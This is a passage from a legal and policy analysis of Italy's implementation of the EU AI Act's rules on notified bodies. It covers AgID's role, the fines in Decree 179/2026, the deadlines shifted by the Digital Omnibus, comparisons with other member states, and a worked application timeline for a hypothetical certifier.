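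Companies slightly too big to be SMEs may create a further problem. Recital 6 of the Digital Omnibus (in Italian, Unione europea, *Regolamento (UE) 2026/1744*, 2026) calls for extending the Act's relief for small companies to "small mid-caps" where appropriate. An independent Esempio with 300 employees would fall into this group. Article 23(13) of the draft gives the lower maximum only to SMEs, including micro-enterprises, and innovative start-ups, so this Esempio could be fined up to €3 million. If the amended Article 99(6) extends the lower maximum to small mid-caps, the EU limit would be €600,000 and the Italian maximum would be unlawfully high.

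Under Article 25, AgID's fines go to the state budget, and the economy ministry then reassigns all the money to AgID, mainly for its work under the decree. This helps AgID, which received no new funds for the task, but a fined company could argue that the agency had a financial interest in the outcome. The arrangement also gives AgID a reason to prefer fines to suspensions, which bring in no money and require it to secure files and write reports.

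### Is the lower Italian maximum lawful?

The draft's lower maximum for notified bodies can be defended on the wording of Article 99(4), which sets fines of "up to" a given amount. Article 99(1) leaves member states to lay down the rules on penalties, and the Act's recitals describe the EU figures as upper limits for setting fines. On this reading, Italy may choose a lower maximum if its penalties remain effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The explanatory report printed by the Senato della Repubblica says the government graded the fines by the nature and gravity of the breach and sought to balance innovation with the public interest. Providers that breach their main duties face the full EU maximum of €15 million or 3%, importers €10 million or 2%, and notified bodies less. AgID can also withdraw a designation, which could be worse than any fine for a specialised certifier.

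The opposing argument is that Article 99(4) already sets the fine each breach "shall be subject to", and that a member state cannot narrow a range set by an EU regulation. The same recitals give harmonisation as a reason for the limits. If each country chose its own maximum, two bodies issuing equally valid certificates would risk very different fines for the same misconduct. The draft is also inconsistent, because its Article 20 lets AgID impose the fines "provided for" in Article 99 while its Article 23 sets lower ones. The government's appeal to innovation is weaker for certifiers than for companies that develop AI, because developers and buyers depend on certificates they can trust.

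The first reading is the more natural one, so a lower maximum is probably lawful in principle. It is more doubtful that €3 million is dissuasive for a large group, because Article 23(11) of the draft counts the turnover of "the company or entity" in its latest approved accounts. If Esempio's parent group had a turnover of €2 billion a year, 1.5% of that would be €30 million, but the maximum based on Esempio's own accounts would still be €3 million. In *ILVA* (2025), a case on data protection fines, the EU Court of Justice held that the maximum depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit. The AI Act also uses the term "undertaking", but the Court has not yet decided what it means there.

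A fined body has no reason to argue that the maximum fine is too low, so a court may never consider this question in an ordinary appeal. The Commission could bring infringement proceedings against Italy, but it would probably wait to see how AgID uses its powers.

### Scarce bodies and lenient bodies

AgID may hesitate to suspend a body if there are few others. If Esempio were the only Italian body for biometrics, its clients would have to find a replacement abroad within the time limits of Article 36, possibly in competition with one another. They would complain to AgID, which also has a mandate to promote Italian AI. AgID could then be tempted to issue repeated mild orders while Esempio's work stayed poor.

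A shortage of notified bodies can delay safety rules, as it did for medical devices. In Regulation 2023/607, the EU postponed deadlines for re-certifying many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because notified bodies lacked the capacity to handle the applications in time. This does not show that any authority spared an incompetent body. AgID has some flexibility during a shortage, because it can restrict just the part of a designation that a body handles badly, and clients can use bodies in other member states.

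When many notified bodies compete, a strict one may lose clients to a more lenient one, because the provider chooses and pays its own notified body. The Act makes it harder to try a second body after a refusal. A provider must declare that it has not submitted the same application to another body, and bodies must inform one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw approval of a quality management system. Neither rule stops a provider from choosing the most lenient body at the start.

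The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, monitored its quality system. The EU Court of Justice recorded in *Schmitt* (2017) that TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to the manufacturer between 1998 and 2008, all announced, and never inspected its business records or ordered an inspection of the devices. The Court held that the law then in force imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records, although a notified body had to act on signs that a device might not comply. The case shows that a supervisor may learn little from announced visits and orderly paperwork, though it does not show that TÜV Rheinland was lenient in order to keep a client.

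AgID could guard against this by choosing a few certificates each year, obtaining the complete files under Article 34 and paying independent experts to repeat the most important tests. For a face-recognition system, they could remeasure error rates on data that neither the provider nor Esempio had selected. This would cost more than reading Esempio's procedures, and AgID would first have to settle whether it could charge Esempio for the work.

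## How far Italy has come against the 2025 and 2026 deadlines

Every member state had to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority for the AI Act by 2 August 2025. The Act's rules on notified bodies began to apply the same day, so a company like Esempio could in principle have applied for designation from then on. The second deadline, 2 August 2026, was the Act's general start date. Providers of Annex III systems, such as face-recognition software, were due to meet the high-risk requirements from that day, and providers of AI in regulated products a year later.

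| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU deadline for naming authorities; the Act's chapters on notified bodies and penalties start to apply |
| 10 October 2025 | Law 132/2025 takes effect and makes AgID the notifying authority |
| 10 June 2026 | The Council of Ministers gives the draft decree its preliminary approval |
| 3 July 2026 | The government sends the draft to parliament |
| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the high-risk duties |
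| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules start to apply |
| 8 October 2026 | Italy publishes Decree 179/2026 |
| 23 October 2026 | The decree takes effect |

### Two delays of different weight

Italy named AgID as its notifying authority 69 days late. The Gazzetta Ufficiale published Law 132/2025 on 25 September 2025, and the law took effect 15 days later. The delay probably did little harm, because no provider needed a certificate yet, though for ten weeks an Italian certifier that wanted to apply early had nowhere to send its application.

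The wait for the decree mattered more, because it left Italy with no fines for notified bodies under the AI Act for almost 15 months. The Act's chapter on penalties had applied since August 2025, but it leaves the detailed rules to member states. AgID could arguably have notified a body during those months, because the Act applies directly and Law 132/2025 already required the agency to define a procedure. It could also have suspended a failing body under Article 36.

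Article 24 of the law gave the government 12 months to adopt the decree. The Council of Ministers approved the draft after eight months. The press release *Comunicato stampa del CdM n. 177/2026* (Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026) presented it together with new rules on AI in education and training. The final decree is dated 7 October 2026, three days before the deadline. The text was still changing late in the process. The government's technical report describes a version with 53 articles, parliament received one with 51, and the published decree has 54.

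Article 70 of the AI Act also obliges each state to tell the Commission which authorities it has chosen. There is no known public record of Italy formally doing so for AgID before Law 132/2025 took effect. The Commission knew of the plan because Italy had sent it the bill in 2024 under the EU procedure for draft technical rules. That procedure is separate from the one in Article 70, and parliament could still amend the bill, so it did not yet designate AgID.

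The draft decree leaves open what role Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body, will have. Italy's formal notification, if it became public, would show what AgID and the government intend, because the Commission asks each state whether it has delegated the assessment and monitoring of notified bodies to its accreditation body.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU published it nine days before the original August 2026 deadline, so cautious providers had to keep preparing for that deadline until late July.

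AgID reversed these dates in a March 2026 report, while the Omnibus was still under negotiation, giving December 2027 for regulated products and August 2028 for Annex III. A maker of face-recognition software who relied on that report would plan for a deadline eight months too late.

When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it cited delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies, as well as the lack of harmonised standards (Commissione UE, 2025). Recital 2 of the final regulation, in the Official Journal of the European Union, repeats both reasons and states that they made compliance more burdensome than expected. Italy, whose law came late and whose decree came later still, contributed to the delays in setting up authorities and conformity assessment, as did most other member states.

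The Commission had wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with the two new dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. This gives providers certainty, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are unfinished.

The rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone AgID's work under them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, most of the Act's remaining rules took effect in August 2026 as planned, and authorities began to enforce the rules that already applied. Member states got an extra year, until August 2027, to open a regulatory sandbox. The Omnibus also gives AgID 16 more months to designate bodies before providers of biometric systems need them.

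### Italy compared with other member states

Many member states were slower than Italy. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a guide to the AI Act, counted nine member states that had designated both kinds of authority, including Italy. Twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one authority in place, and six had designated neither. Italy was the only one of the five most populous member states in the first group, as Germany, France, Spain and Poland were still working on legislation.

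Denmark's Law No. 467 took effect on 2 August 2025, the day of the deadline, and made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the contact point for the EU. Italy is therefore not alone in giving the task to a digitalisation agency, and Denmark gave its agency more power than Italy did. Italy's law is broader, but Denmark's was in force seven weeks before Italy's was signed. The common description of Italy as the first EU country with a national law implementing the Act, which the Institute repeats, is therefore wrong.

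Hungary chose its existing National Accreditation Authority as notifying authority. Because that organisation already assesses certifiers, Hungary does not have to decide how to split the work between two organisations, as Italy does with AgID and Accredia. However, the same organisation both judges a certifier's competence and decides whether to notify it, so it has to separate the two tasks internally.

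Germany's cabinet approved a bill in February 2026 that would make the Federal Network Agency both notifying and market surveillance authority. As of mid-June, both chambers of parliament still had to pass it. German certifiers therefore had no designated authority to apply to, while Italian certifiers had AgID.

These comparisons cover only whether countries have named their authorities. A country can do that in one line of a law without being able to process an application.

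### What AgID has published so far

As of early December 2026, no AgID procedure or application form for companies that want to become notified bodies has been found, although one may exist. The agency's March report introduces the AI Act and harmonised standards. It contains checklists for providers and for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, but none for companies that want to assess those systems. It advises businesses to consider in good time whether they will need a notified body, and says that further documents will follow.

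Esempio could apply without a form by sending a letter with the documents that the AI Act requires. Article 29 of the Act gives it the right to apply, and Italian administrative law obliges an authority to answer an application with a reasoned decision. This would be risky, though, because AgID might later ask for evidence in another format or on a point that the company had not expected.

It is unclear whether AgID has published its fees, signed an agreement with Accredia or issued rules for penalty proceedings. AgID could manage without penalty rules until there are notified bodies to fine. It needs the fees sooner, because the *Relazione tecnica* justifies the absence of new money partly by pointing to the audit fees that notified bodies will pay. Until AgID publishes a tariff, it has no obvious way to collect those fees, and a small certifier cannot calculate whether the business is worth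 entering. An agreement with Accredia matters most to companies deciding now whether to seek accreditation first.

The most direct way to check progress is to search the NANDO database, which is open to anyone, by country and EU law. No announcement of an Italian body notified under the AI Act had come to light by early December 2026, but a body can be notified without a press release, so the number can only be confirmed there. The search should be limited to the AI Act, because NANDO also lists Italian bodies for medical devices, lifts and other products, and those listings do not show that a body may assess biometric AI.

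### Staff and money

The *Relazione tecnica* describes AgID's staff and funds as persistently limited, says that the agency constantly has to prioritize its tasks, and repeats a call for a gradual increase in both staff and funds. It still concludes that AgID can take on its new tasks step by step, because they resemble its existing ones and the agency already has the necessary skills "at least in part".

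This is plausible for the administrative work, because AgID knows how to run a procedure, read an audit report and keep a register. The argument is weaker for the technical work, since supervising electronic signatures does not teach staff how to judge a test of face-recognition errors. The report does not specify which skills are missing, and its explanation of the articles on AgID's new role gives no estimate of how many applications the agency expects or how many people would handle them.

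The other four authorities are better resourced. According to the same report, ACN's budget and specialist staff have grown steadily since it was founded in 2021, and it may employ up to 669 people in 2026. The Bank of Italy has its own budget, and CONSOB and IVASS collect contributions from the firms they supervise. AgID is the only one of the five for which the government admits a shortage.

The report accompanied a draft, but the final decree is unlikely to have changed this. Article 24(6) of Law 132/2025 requires the authorities to carry out the decree with their existing resources, and a government acting under powers delegated by parliament cannot simply ignore that condition. Parliament could give AgID more staff through the annual budget law, which it normally passes in December, and even a few specialists would help.

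### Only one standard is ready

The harmonised standards are even further behind than AgID. European Parliament Research traces the delay to May 2023, when the Commission asked the standardisation organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first standard, on quality management systems for providers of AI systems, while the others were still in development.

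According to AgID's March report, the request covers quality management, risk management, data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider of emotion-recognition software can now follow a European standard for quality management, but it has none for deciding how accurate the software must be or how to test its training data for bias. The one finished standard is therefore not enough for the provider to assess its own system.

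A provider that follows a standard published by CEN and CENELEC benefits from the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so for the October standard.

The delay in standards means more biometric work for notified bodies, so more companies may find it worthwhile to become one. But the bodies will have to decide for themselves what error rate is acceptable, and AgID will have to judge whether they are able to. Two competent bodies could reach different conclusions about the same system. The standard on quality management does help, because examining the provider's quality management system is half of a notified body's job.

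### When a first body would have to apply

Because the notification procedure has time limits, one can count backwards from 2 December 2027. Suppose a provider wants to launch a new face-recognition system on that day and Esempio needs six months to assess it. Six months is an assumption, since the AI Act sets no time limit for the assessment, and a first assessment without finished standards could well take longer.

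Esempio would then have to be ready to work by 2 June 2027. The table subtracts the objection period (two weeks or two months) and then the time for AgID's decision (30 or 90 days).

| Step | With an accreditation certificate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Esempio starts its first assessment | 2 June 2027 | 2 June 2027 |
| AgID sends the notification | 19 May 2027 | 2 April 2027 |
| Esempio applies, if AgID takes 30 days | 19 April 2027 | 3 March 2027 |
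| Esempio applies, if AgID takes 90 days | 18 February 2027 | 2 January 2027 |

An applicant without accreditation would therefore be safest applying at the very start of January 2027, less than a month away. These dates leave no room for delay, but AgID can suspend the time limit once, for up to 30 days, to obtain missing information, and an objection would halt the process for an unknown time.

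The accredited route is faster only for a company that already has its certificate. If Accredia needed six months to assess Esempio, the company would have had to start in August 2026 to apply by 18 February. If it started on 5 December 2026, it could apply in early June 2027 and, if AgID took 90 days, begin work in mid-September, with 11 weeks left for the first assessment. Applying directly to AgID is now quicker for a company that has not yet begun, but it also requires the most work from AgID's limited staff.

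If Italy missed these dates, Italian providers could still enter the market by hiring a notified body from another member state, provided one had capacity. They would need no certificate for systems already on the market before December 2027 unless they significantly changed the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Italian certifiers would be the first to lose, because potential clients might sign contracts abroad and stay there, since changing notified bodies takes time and money.

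AgID can still avoid this outcome, but it would have to publish its procedure and fees around the turn of the year. If it waited until summer 2027, an Italian body could still be listed in NANDO by December, but that body would not have had time to certify anything.
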